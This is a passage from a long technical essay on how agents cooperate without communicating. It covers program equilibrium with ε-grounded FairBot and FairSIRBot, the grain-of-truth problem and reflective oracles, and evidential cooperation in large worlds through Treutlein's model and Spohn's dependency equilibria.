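### Cooperating outright with a small probability

The same problem appears in the prisoner's dilemma when a program runs its opponent's program and copies the result. As Oesterheld explained to Filan in *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, copying works if one player submits the copying program first, because the other player can then see that cooperating will bring cooperation. But if both players submit copying programs at once, each program keeps running the other and neither finishes.

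*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids an endless chain of simulations with the simulating FairBot (in full, ε-grounded FairBot). This program cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies the result, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average. The chain has exactly n runs with probability ε(1 − ε)^(n−1), so with ε at 0.05, fewer than one chain in twenty goes beyond 60 runs.

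Filan thought this was a little wasteful, since the programs mostly go back and forth without gaining any information. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the simulations, because every chain between two such programs ends in cooperation.

A defector gains little. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability c. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and with the usual payoffs the opponent expects

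1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below one half. With ε at 0.05, a constant defector gets 1.1 and FairBot gets 0.95, which is 0.05 less than it would get by defecting. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness in a repeated game, where it loses a point to a defector in the first round and nothing afterwards. If each round is the last with probability ε, the game averages 1/ε rounds, so tit-for-tat also loses ε points per round.

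### Why simulations multiply

With three players, a program designed to secure everyone's cooperation has to simulate two opponents. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, or 1.9 if ε is 0.05. After ten levels there would be about 600 simulations, and the number would keep growing. The same problem arises with only two players when values are private, because a program has to check both whether its opponent will disclose its values and whether the opponent will keep the agreement.

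Simulating one opponent at random would stop the growth but lose information. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. The others can bring it below 6 only if player 1 takes 3 of its points and player 3 also defects, which leaves it with 5. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and finds it defecting, player 1 can't tell which of the two to punish, because player 2 may be punishing player 3 for a defection deeper in the simulation.

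A shared random signal solves the problem. All the programs read the same list of random numbers, one for each level of simulation. If a level's number is below ε, every program at that level stops, however many there are. The average number of levels is still 1/ε.

The programs need to agree on the signal and how to use it. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of randomness and no obvious way to choose one. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the method, but added that programs with slightly different values of ε will still stop.

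A program without a shared signal can pass its own private list of random numbers to everything it simulates, so that its simulations stop together. But each player then simulates a different history. Suppose two players must act together to punish Alice, who defects with probability 5%. If each simulates her once with its own random numbers, both will see her defect only 0.25% of the time. More often, one will punish her while the other cooperates. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that, without a shared signal, programs that work by simulation can't support all the payoffs that exact-match programs can.

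### How ε-grounded FairSIRBot works

DiGiovanni and Clifton combine the small probability ε with a shared signal in a program they call ε-grounded FairSIRBot (SIR stands for "strategic information revelation"). Other programs can call it in two ways. An act call returns an action, and a disclosure call returns a list of the players to whom it will disclose its owner's type.

A call at any level can read the random numbers for its own level and the next level down, but it isn't given its level number. Otherwise, a program could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game. In the description below, "low" means less than ε, and "its part" means the action the agreed plan assigns to that player.

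An act call (lines 1–17 of the published algorithm) works as follows:

- **Lines 2–5.** If the next level's number is not low, it makes a disclosure call to every other program. If any of them would withhold its owner's type from anybody, it goes to line 12.
- **Lines 6–7.** If they all disclose and its own level's number is low, it plays its part without further checks.
- **Lines 8–11.** If its own number is not low, it makes an act call to every other program, and plays its part if they all play theirs.
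- **Line 12.** Otherwise it punishes.
- **Lines 13–17.** If the next level's number is low, it makes shortened disclosure calls, which end as soon as the other program tries to call anything else. It plays its part if all the others disclose, and otherwise punishes.

A disclosure call (lines 18–30) is more selective about who benefits:

- **Lines 20–21.** If its own number is low, it discloses to everybody.
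- **Lines 22–26.** If not, it makes both kinds of call to every other program, and discloses to everybody if they would all disclose and play their parts.
- **Lines 27–30.** Failing that, it decides player by player. It discloses to a player whose program discloses to it, provided that program is punishing too or the next level's number is low.

The last rule lets punishers share their types with each other while usually hiding those types from the player they are punishing, as the theorem requires.

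Suppose ε is 0.05, both countries submit this program, and the first four random numbers are 0.62, 0.31, 0.02 and 0.04. At level 1, the next number, 0.31, is not low, so country 1's act call makes a disclosure call to country 2's program at level 2. That call makes a disclosure call and an act call at level 3. The disclosure call succeeds at once because 0.02 is low. Because 0.04 is also low, the act call makes a shortened disclosure call at level 4, which succeeds at once, and then plays its part. Country 2's program therefore discloses at level 2.

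Country 1's number, 0.62, is not low, so its program still has to check country 2's action. It makes an act call at level 2, which finds that 0.02 is low, confirms disclosure with a shortened call, and plays its part. Country 1's program then plays its part too.

All the simulations are certain to stop once two consecutive numbers are low. The low number at one level settles the disclosure calls there, and the low number at the next settles the act calls. Each pair of levels has a fixed positive probability of producing two low numbers, so this eventually happens with probability 1. The shortened calls handle opponents that are not copies. Such an opponent might respond to a disclosure call by calling further programs without end, and the shortened call stops this. The opponent's own calls to FairSIRBot then finish, so the opponent does too, unless it would run forever by itself.

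But this can take a long time. If ε is 0.05, it takes about 400 levels on average to get two low numbers in a row, and the number of calls can double at each level. Whoever runs the programs could avoid the doubling by storing results, because copies of the program that receive the same call at the same level always give the same answer.

### What the program gives up

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if every player submits this program, they all carry out the agreed plan, and nobody can expect to gain more than δ by switching to another program. Here

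δ = ū((1 − ε)^−2 − 1),

and ū is the highest payoff that any player could get in the game. The result covers any agreement that their theorem on exact-match devices allows. The square appears because FairSIRBot reliably punishes a deviation only if neither of the first two random numbers is low, which has probability (1 − ε)².

With ε at 0.05, δ is about 11% of ū. In the war example, the highest payoff is 1.15, which country 1 receives if it gets the whole territory and makes a successful sneak attack, so δ is about 0.12. This is more than the 0.1 that each country gains from peace, so the guarantee is too weak to be very useful. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts δ to 0.023 but raises the average number of levels to about 10,000.

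A defector can get some of this gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program could always disclose, and defect only when its own level's number is low. FairSIRBot checks its opponent's action only when neither of the first two numbers is low, and it makes that check at level 2, where this program will then cooperate. FairSIRBot therefore always cooperates with the program, which averages 2 + ε by defecting a fraction ε of the time. The simpler FairBot doesn't have this weakness, because its opponent can't see the random number that decides whether FairBot cooperates outright.

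FairSIRBot can also leak its owner's type to a player that the others are punishing, because lines 20–21 disclose that type to everybody.

Another drawback of the shortened calls is that FairSIRBot punishes some players who would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that this happens with low probability, but it is certain against some opponents. For example, a plain copier discloses and plays its part only after running FairSIRBot and finding that it does both. A shortened call always cuts the copier off before it can disclose. A full call succeeds only if FairSIRBot plays its part in a deeper simulation, where it faces the same problem. The simulations have to end somewhere, and they never end with FairSIRBot playing its part, so it always punishes the copier. By contrast, the simpler FairBot and a plain copier always cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

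Both players also need to know that the programs they have read are the ones that will act. Publishing a program may give away the type it was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this is a particular risk if the program is a neural network without cleanly separated parts. They suggest separating the code for the player's strategy from the code for its private information, and publishing only the strategy. Alternatively, the players could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the resulting actions and the types that the programs agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

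### What separated agents lack

Acausal traders cannot read each other's programs or verify each other's types. They share no random signal, and they never meet to run each program on its actual counterpart. Simulating each other might make up for part of this.

An agent that can't read its partner's program could partly make up for this by working out which programs are likely and simulating those. If it has good grounds for its guesses, it may predict its partner about as well as if it had read the code. But it will usually be left with several candidates, so it will get a probability of cooperation, whereas FairSIRBot gets a yes or a no.

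Simulation can't create a shared signal, because agents who simulate each other in separate places draw separate random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players could all use the same natural source of randomness, but agents that can't observe each other may have no source they can all observe. Two of the simpler FairBots don't need a shared signal, though, and neither do larger groups if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player. In these games, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulating programs with only private random numbers can support a wide range of cooperative outcomes, including full cooperation in the three-player example. Treutlein's model of ECL makes the same assumption about payoffs.

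Verification is harder to replace with simulation. An agent can simulate a partner with particular values and learn what it would do, but the agent chose those values itself, so the result is no evidence that such a partner exists. Simulation also undermines conditional disclosure, because a model accurate enough to predict what a partner will do probably has to include the partner's values. The partner can't then withhold them from the agent that modelled it.

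FairSIRBot can punish one program it meets and cooperate with the next. An agent that only simulates its partners never meets them, so it can't treat them individually. It can refuse to help a value system whose holders it expects to defect, but it can't help the holders who would cooperate without also helping those who would defect.

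## Can an agent's prior over partners include agents like itself?

An agent that can't read its partner's program needs a prior over the programs the partner might be running. If the partner reasons the same way, the agent's prior has to include a program whose own prior includes the agent's program. It isn't obvious that two such priors can exist.

Whether an agent's prior can include agents like itself is called the grain-of-truth problem. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent has chosen. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with private beliefs about the opponent's strategy, and plays a best reply to those beliefs, updating them as the game goes on. The paper shows that if both players'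 beliefs contain a grain of truth, both eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The prior probability of the true hypothesis can be tiny, because evidence raises its probability relative to any hypothesis that predicts worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard result that limits a Bayesian agent's total prediction loss to an amount proportional to log(1/w), where w is that prior probability. Cutting w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this limit. But if w is zero, no evidence can raise the hypothesis's probability above zero.

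### Classes that leave out their own best replies

A prior over a small class of strategies can include agents like the one that holds it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates for a set number of rounds, which may be zero or infinite, and then defects forever. It also starts defecting forever as soon as its opponent defects. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, its best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This reply is itself in the class, so the opponent can give it some probability.

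This no longer holds if the class includes tit-for-tat. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is a "switcher", which cooperates for ten rounds and then always defects, and a 40% chance that it is tit-for-tat. If the player cooperates for ten rounds, it can't tell them apart. The table compares three plans for round 11 onwards, with the usual payoffs.

| Plan from round 11 | Rounds 11–13 against the switcher | Rounds 11–13 against tit-for-tat | Expected total | Expected payoff per later round |
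|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the opponent defects | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Defect once, then cooperate again if the opponent cooperated in round 11 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Defect forever | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The second plan is best for a patient player, but it isn't in the class. Tit-for-tat never defects first, and the other strategies never go back to cooperating.

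Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that once the opponent's prior includes it, the opponent's best reply may change to a strategy outside the first player's class. Adding that reply may change the first player's best reply again, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best replies to priors over its own strategies.

The class of all computable strategies is much larger but has the same gap. A player responding to a prior over every program must handle programs that run forever without producing an action, and no program can identify all of them. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, plans perfectly against a prior over a very broad class of environments that programs can generate. But AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to belong to that class, so its prior leaves out every environment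 that contains another AIXI.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players have sufficiently diverse beliefs and play best replies to them, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Computation is therefore not the only difficulty in giving an agent a prior that includes agents like itself.

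The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if they choose the same side, and the other player wins if they don't. Suppose the matcher can learn to predict any strategy in a diverse class of deterministic strategies, and its own best reply is in that class. The class should then also contain a simple variant of that reply, which computes the matcher's choice and plays the opposite. The matcher would lose every round against this variant. But it would also learn to predict the variant, and would then win every round. This is a contradiction, so the matcher's best reply must be outside the class.

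Nachbar later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). One condition of the general result is that no action is always at least as good as the others, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

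### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's code. If each predicts the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. No other method lets both predict correctly either, because one of them always loses, and it would have chosen the other side if it had predicted correctly.

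A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this contradiction. Given a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, the oracle answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability above p. The program can itself consult the same oracle.

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

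Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may then give either answer.

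A player can use such an oracle to choose between two actions without running its opponent. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u₁ and u₀ be the expected payoffs of the two actions. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. It is above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which is how players come to randomise in matching pennies.

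Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the assurance game used earlier to explain secret handshakes, for example, one oracle makes both players cooperate, another makes both defect, and a third makes each cooperate half the time. The oracle that players share therefore determines which equilibrium they play.

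### A prior that contains its equals

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a class of environments that contains its own best replies. The class consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. A weighted average of all these environments is also in the class. An agent can find its best action against that average by consulting the oracle, so a program with the same oracle can carry out the best reply. An agent can therefore give some probability to other agents that have the same kind of prior and are just as powerful as it is.

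No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, though it can't compute how close each approximation is.

Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents that don't know what game they are playing may never learn to play best responses to each other. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always chooses heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, though either player could win every round by adapting to the other. But neither will ever try to adapt if each is almost certain that breaking its routine would mean getting nothing forever.

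Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to correct its mistakes. They prove that if every agent does this in a computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best reply approaches 1. The proof requires the agents to share an oracle, have finitely many possible actions and observations, and discount future payoffs. The agents may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise.

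*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects this work. The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian players with these priors, but didn't fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues prove it for known repeated games, where the players don't need Thompson sampling. They also show that limit-computable strategies based on Thompson sampling converge on best replies in any unknown computable game. The game can be a single endless one instead of a repeated one, and the players may not know at first that the others exist.

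They also explain why Nachbar's result doesn't rule this out. His argument assumes that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the randomised strategy is reasonably likely to take. But the oracle's class includes a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, so each at some point takes an action that this strategy would never take.

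Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, although they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption is demanding for partners who never communicate, because there are many reflective oracles and no obvious way to settle on one. The partners need the oracle's answers to have the same probabilities, but they don't need to share its random draws, as they would with the shared signal that FairSIRBot uses.

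An agent that never observes its partners can't use the convergence results either. If it gives its actual partner a probability of one in a million, it will never see any actions by that partner that could raise it. For this agent, the results show that a consistent prior can include agents like itself, but not how much probability it should give them.

### Sound priors can still lead to defection

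In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, accurate beliefs about the other player don't lead to cooperation, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Players that use a reflective oracle also defect. Dividing the usual payoffs by three puts them between 0 and 1, and defecting then gains a player 1/3 whatever the other player does. The player's comparison program therefore outputs "defect" with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above 1/2, so the player defects under every reflective oracle.

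Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), warns that two agents using Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating, because always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The outcome depends partly on their priors.

For example, suppose each player considers only two strategies for its opponent. One always defects, and the other cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Each round counts 90% as much as the one before. If a player thinks the two strategies are equally likely, it expects a total of 14.5 from cooperating until the other defects and 11 from always defecting. If it thinks its opponent is 95% likely to always defect, it expects 9.55 from cooperating until the other defects and 10.1 from always defecting.

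Two players with the first prior cooperate forever, and two with the second defect forever. In both cases, each player gives substantial probability to the strategy its opponent uses, though the pessimistic players are right about each other only because both are pessimistic.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

In the models above, a player's own choice gives it no information about what the others are choosing at the same time. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents judge each action only by what it would cause, and Kalai and Lehrer's players treat one another's strategies as independent.

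Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their "embedded" agents have a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour as well as everyone else's. When an agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it takes that action. If other agents in those universes reason similarly, considering the action also changes what the agent expects them to do.

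Suppose an agent is about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is an exact copy, which will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent cooperates, the probability that its opponent cooperates is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent expects 1.6 points. If it defects, that probability is 0.2, so it expects 1.4. An agent that ignores the evidence its own choice provides about its opponent's choice uses the same probability in both cases, so it always expects to gain a point by defecting.

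More generally, let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and b the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2a and defecting 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better if

a − b > 1/2.

This is essentially the threshold for Halpern and Pass's translucent players, whose opponents may notice a planned defection and respond. Here the opponent does not notice the plan, and its choice is related to the agent's only because the two are similar.

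An agent can predict its own behaviour without drawing conclusions about other agents from it. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, has beliefs about its own strategy but keeps them separate from its beliefs about the environment. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a consistent version of it. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI learns nothing about other agents from its own actions, so it would still defect against a copy of itself.

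Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have good reason to expect partners similar to themselves. Agents may share an origin, like organisms with common genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or they may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a prior favouring simpler universes always creates some dependence between an agent's behaviour and its environment, because two similar agents take less information to describe than two unrelated ones.

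This dependence may be too weak to support cooperation. In the example above, a − b equals the probability that the opponent is a copy. If that probability is 10% instead of 60%, the agent expects 1.1 from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting.

The grain-of-truth problem arises for embedded agents too, because the true universe contains the agent and its prior. Meulemans and colleagues solve it in two ways, by extending reflective oracles and by using a new idealised predictor that can predict universes containing agents that use it. They prove that if an agent gives the true universe a positive probability, its predictions of its own actions and observations become accurate over time.

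They also prove that the agents' play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. They adapt the idea from dependency equilibrium. Unlike Nash equilibrium, it allows two copies to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The equilibrium is "subjective" because agents are guaranteed to make accurate predictions only about what actually happens, so some of the beliefs that support it may be false. An agent that always defects learns how often similar agents defect alongside it, but never finds out whether they would have cooperated if it had. It may therefore keep defecting because it wrongly believes that a − b is below one half. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that agents reach an equilibrium based on their true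 similarities. An agent that acts only once and never observes its partners can't test either probability, so its estimate of a − b comes entirely from its prior.

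## How can agents cooperate with partners they never observe?

An agent that never observes its partners can still form expectations about what they will do if its own choice is evidence about theirs. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies this idea to the whole universe. According to the EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

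Treutlein argues that the universe is probably very large or infinite, so it probably contains many civilisations too far apart ever to affect each other. Some of them will make decisions in much the same way as humans but want different things. Pursuing one goal in one place often brings diminishing returns, so civilisations that care about what happens elsewhere could all do better if each spent some effort on the others' goals. They can't propose this to each other or enforce it, but a civilisation that decides to help learns that others who reason as it does have probably decided to help too.

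### Is evidence about others a reason to act?

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. If an agent's helping is evidence that distant civilisations are helping too, that counts in favour of helping. Causal decision theorists can agree that the choices are correlated and still deny that this is a reason to help. On their view, the agent's choice has no effect on what distant civilisations do, so an agent that helps them gives something up and gets nothing back.

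Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus explain in *Dependency Equilibria* that the causal view treats a choice as an intervention from outside, cut off from anything that might have caused it. A choice with no earlier causes can't share a cause with anyone else's choice, so it can be evidence only about its own effects.

They reply that players' beliefs and desires do cause their choices, and that these may have influenced each other long before the game. The two prisoners in the original dilemma, for example, may have committed many crimes together. Distant civilisations have no such shared past, but Treutlein suggests that the similarity between their ways of deciding might count as an abstract common cause. Alternatively, their decisions might be logically dependent, in the way that two calculators working out the same sum will agree though neither affects the other.

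Treutlein bases his model on evidential decision theory, but he notes that functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating with an exact copy.

### Treutlein's model

Treutlein wrote most of his paper in 2018 and published a revised version in 2023. Each player in his model is a civilisation in its own part of the universe, and its type describes what it values and what it can do. He makes these assumptions:

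- **Many players.** There are n civilisations, and everyone knows n. Treutlein thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite, but finds it plausible that a solution to the problem of comparing infinite totals wouldn't change his conclusions.
- **Utilities that add up.** A civilisation's utility is the sum of what each civilisation contributes to it. This leaves out anyone who cares about average happiness across the universe, or who values extra amounts of some good less when there is already plenty of it elsewhere. The model does allow diminishing returns within each civilisation's own region.
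- **Only types matter.** Civilisations of the same type have the same beliefs and options, and nobody can distinguish between distant civilisations except by type.
- **A common prior.** Everyone starts with the same prior over types, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem.
- **One decision.** Each civilisation settles on a policy once and doesn't revise it later.

Let α be a plan that assigns an action to each type, and let u(t′→t, α) be the utility that one civilisation of type t′ produces for type t under that plan. The posterior p(t′|t) is the probability that a civilisation of type t gives to any other civilisation being of type t′. The expected utility of type t is then

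EU_t(α) = u(t→t, α) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′→t, α), summed over all types t′.

The first term is what the civilisation produces for itself. The second is the number of other civilisations multiplied by what it expects each one to produce for it. The sum includes the civilisation's own type, because others with the same values also produce things it cares about.

Treutlein's example has two types of civilisation, A and B. A civilisation that acts selfishly produces 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other. One that compromises produces 2 units for each type. If only one A and one B exist, and both know this, they face the usual prisoner's dilemma with 2 points added to every payoff.

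Suppose there are n civilisations, and each thinks any other is equally likely to be type A or type B. The table gives each type's expected utility.

| Number of civilisations | Everyone is selfish | Everyone compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 18 | 22 |
| 101 | 153 | 202 |

With only two civilisations, compromising doesn't pay, because half the time both have the same values and there is nothing to trade. A civilisation that compromises always loses 1 unit of its own production. When everyone compromises, it gains 2 units from each civilisation of the other type and loses 1 unit from each other civilisation of its own type, so it gains an average of half a unit per other civilisation.

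### When a compromise benefits a type

Let β be what everyone would do by default and α a proposed compromise. Type t does at least as well under the compromise if

[u(t→t, α) − u(t→t, β)] + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × [u(t′→t, α) − u(t′→t, β)] ≥ 0.

The first bracket is the change in what the civilisation produces for itself. It occurs once, while the changes in what others produce occur n − 1 times. Dividing everything by n − 1 therefore makes the first bracket negligible when n is large. Moving the civilisation's own type to the right-hand side then gives

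Σ p(t′|t) × [u(t′→t, α) − u(t′→t, β)] ≥ p(t|t) × [u(t→t, β) − u(t→t, α)],

where the sum now covers only the other types. The left side is what other types add by compromising, and the right side is what the civilisation's own type gives up. Both are weighted by how common the civilisation thinks each type is. (Treutlein's introduction prints the left side with its sign reversed, but his formal result has the signs used here.)

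A type A civilisation has reason to count the sacrifices that other As make, because it values what they would have produced for their shared goals. If all As compromise, it loses part of that production as well as part of its own.

In the example, type A gains from the compromise if 2 × p(B|A) is greater than p(A|A), so it must think that more than a third of the other civilisations are Bs. Type B must likewise think that more than a third are As.

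### Why independent choices produce no trade

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each civilisation treats the others' actions as independent of its own, so its choice affects only the first term of the expected utility formula, which is what it produces for itself. Acting selfishly produces 3 units and compromising produces 2, so every civilisation acts selfishly, however many others there are and whatever it believes about them. Treutlein proves that in such an equilibrium of any game that meets his assumptions, each type does what is best for its own values in its own region.

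In a universe of 101 civilisations, each would gain 49 units if everyone compromised, but a civilisation that compromised alone would lose 1 unit.

Allowing the players' actions to be correlated isn't enough to change this. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007), an earlier paper with the same main title, discusses correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own part. The players are in equilibrium if none of them would gain by disobeying while the others obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. The actions may be correlated, but a player who considers disobeying still assumes that the others will obey.

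### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn's alternative drops that assumption. He thought of it in the early 1980s but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. For two players, let p(b|a) be the probability that the other player does b, given that this player does a. The distribution is an equilibrium if, for every action a that the player might take and every alternative a′,

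Σ p(b|a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b|a′) × u(a′, b), summed over the other player's actions b,

and the same holds for the other player. Each side uses the probabilities that go with its own action, so a player who considers a different action also revises its expectations of the other player.

If a player is certain to cooperate, the probabilities of the other player's actions given that the first player defects are undefined. Spohn therefore starts with distributions that give every action a nonzero probability, then lets some of those probabilities shrink towards zero.

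Suppose both players cooperate with probability 99% and both defect with probability 1%. With the usual payoffs, a player expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it prefers to cooperate. This remains true as the probability of mutual defection approaches zero, so mutual cooperation with certainty is a dependency equilibrium.

Weaker dependence can also support some cooperation. If the other player cooperates with probability 75% when this one does and 25% when it doesn't, the difference is one half, which is exactly the threshold for embedded agents. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 1.5, so each player cooperating half the time is also an equilibrium.

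These probabilities describe what players believe about each other, not how they should randomise. If each agent randomised separately, their actions would become independent again.

To apply the concept to types A and B, suppose that all civilisations of the same type act alike. Let x be the probability that the Bs compromise if the As do, and y the probability that they compromise if the As act selfishly. With ten other civilisations, each equally likely to be A or B, a type A civilisation expects 12 + 10x from compromising and 18 + 10y from acting selfishly. Compromising is better if x − y is above 0.6. In a very large universe the threshold falls to 0.5. With only one other civilisation, the threshold would be 1.5, but x − y can't exceed 1, so no belief about the Bs could justify compromising.

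Treutlein also cites an argument by MacAskill, Vallinder and others that ECL may matter even to an agent that mostly believes causal decision theory. With 101 civilisations that all choose alike, an evidential reasoner expects to gain 49 units by compromising, while a causal reasoner expects to lose 1. If the agent can compare these amounts directly across the two theories, it should compromise as long as it gives evidential decision theory a probability above 2%. Both this comparison and the assumption that everyone chooses alike are open to dispute.

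### Nearly any improvement is an equilibrium

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example of a general result. Spohn proved for two players that any pair of actions that gives both at least as much as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this to any number of players with private types, showing that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as much as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium does.

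The proof constructs a set of beliefs that makes the plan the best choice:

1. Everyone believes that all players will almost certainly follow the plan, and that otherwise they will play the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
2. A player that considers departing from the plan therefore concludes that it must be in the unlikely second case, where the others play the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
3. By definition, no action does better against that equilibrium than the player's own part in it. The player can't expect more from departing than the equilibrium would give it.
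4. The plan gives the player at least that much, so following the plan is best. This remains true as the probability of the second case shrinks to zero.

With eleven civilisations, for example, following the compromise gives 22. If a civilisation considers anything else, it expects all the others to be selfish, so it can get at most 18.

The theorem shows that some beliefs would support the plan, but it gives no reason to hold them. The beliefs used in the proof are also rather strange. Under them, a civilisation that considered being slightly more generous than the plan requires would have to conclude that everyone else had abandoned the plan altogether.

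The recommendation is also weak because so many plans qualify. Treutlein proves a version in which each type can devote any share of its effort to the compromise. In a large universe where each type thinks the two are equally common, each benefits as long as the other devotes at least half as large a share as it does. Both types could then devote all their effort to the compromise, or both could devote 1%. The As could also devote twice as large a share as the Bs, in which case the Bs would get all the gains. All of these are dependency equilibria, and so is everyone being selfish. Choosing between them requires some theory of bargaining.

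Some dependency equilibria are worse than any Nash equilibrium. In one of Spohn's examples, Ann prefers a Bach concert and Bob prefers Stravinsky, but both mainly want to go together. Each gets 2 points if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In the worst Nash equilibrium, where they choose independently, each gets 2/3 of a point on average. In one dependency equilibrium, they always go to different concerts and get nothing. Neither expects to gain by switching, because each believes the other would switch too.

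Treutlein accepts that dependency equilibrium does not by itself narrow down what agents should believe about each other. The concept also requires all players to share the same beliefs about how their actions are related, an assumption he considers too strong unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns those beliefs. Spohn and colleagues describe ways in which players who keep revising their beliefs could reach a common dependency equilibrium, although the process may never settle.

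An agent may also be unable to form these conditional beliefs before it decides. To predict what similar civilisations will do if it compromises, a civilisation has to consider how they will predict it, and its own policy for responding to them may affect the answer. Treutlein therefore thinks that agents can't neatly separate forming conditional beliefs from choosing an action. In a comment on a draft, Max Daniel said this was related to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

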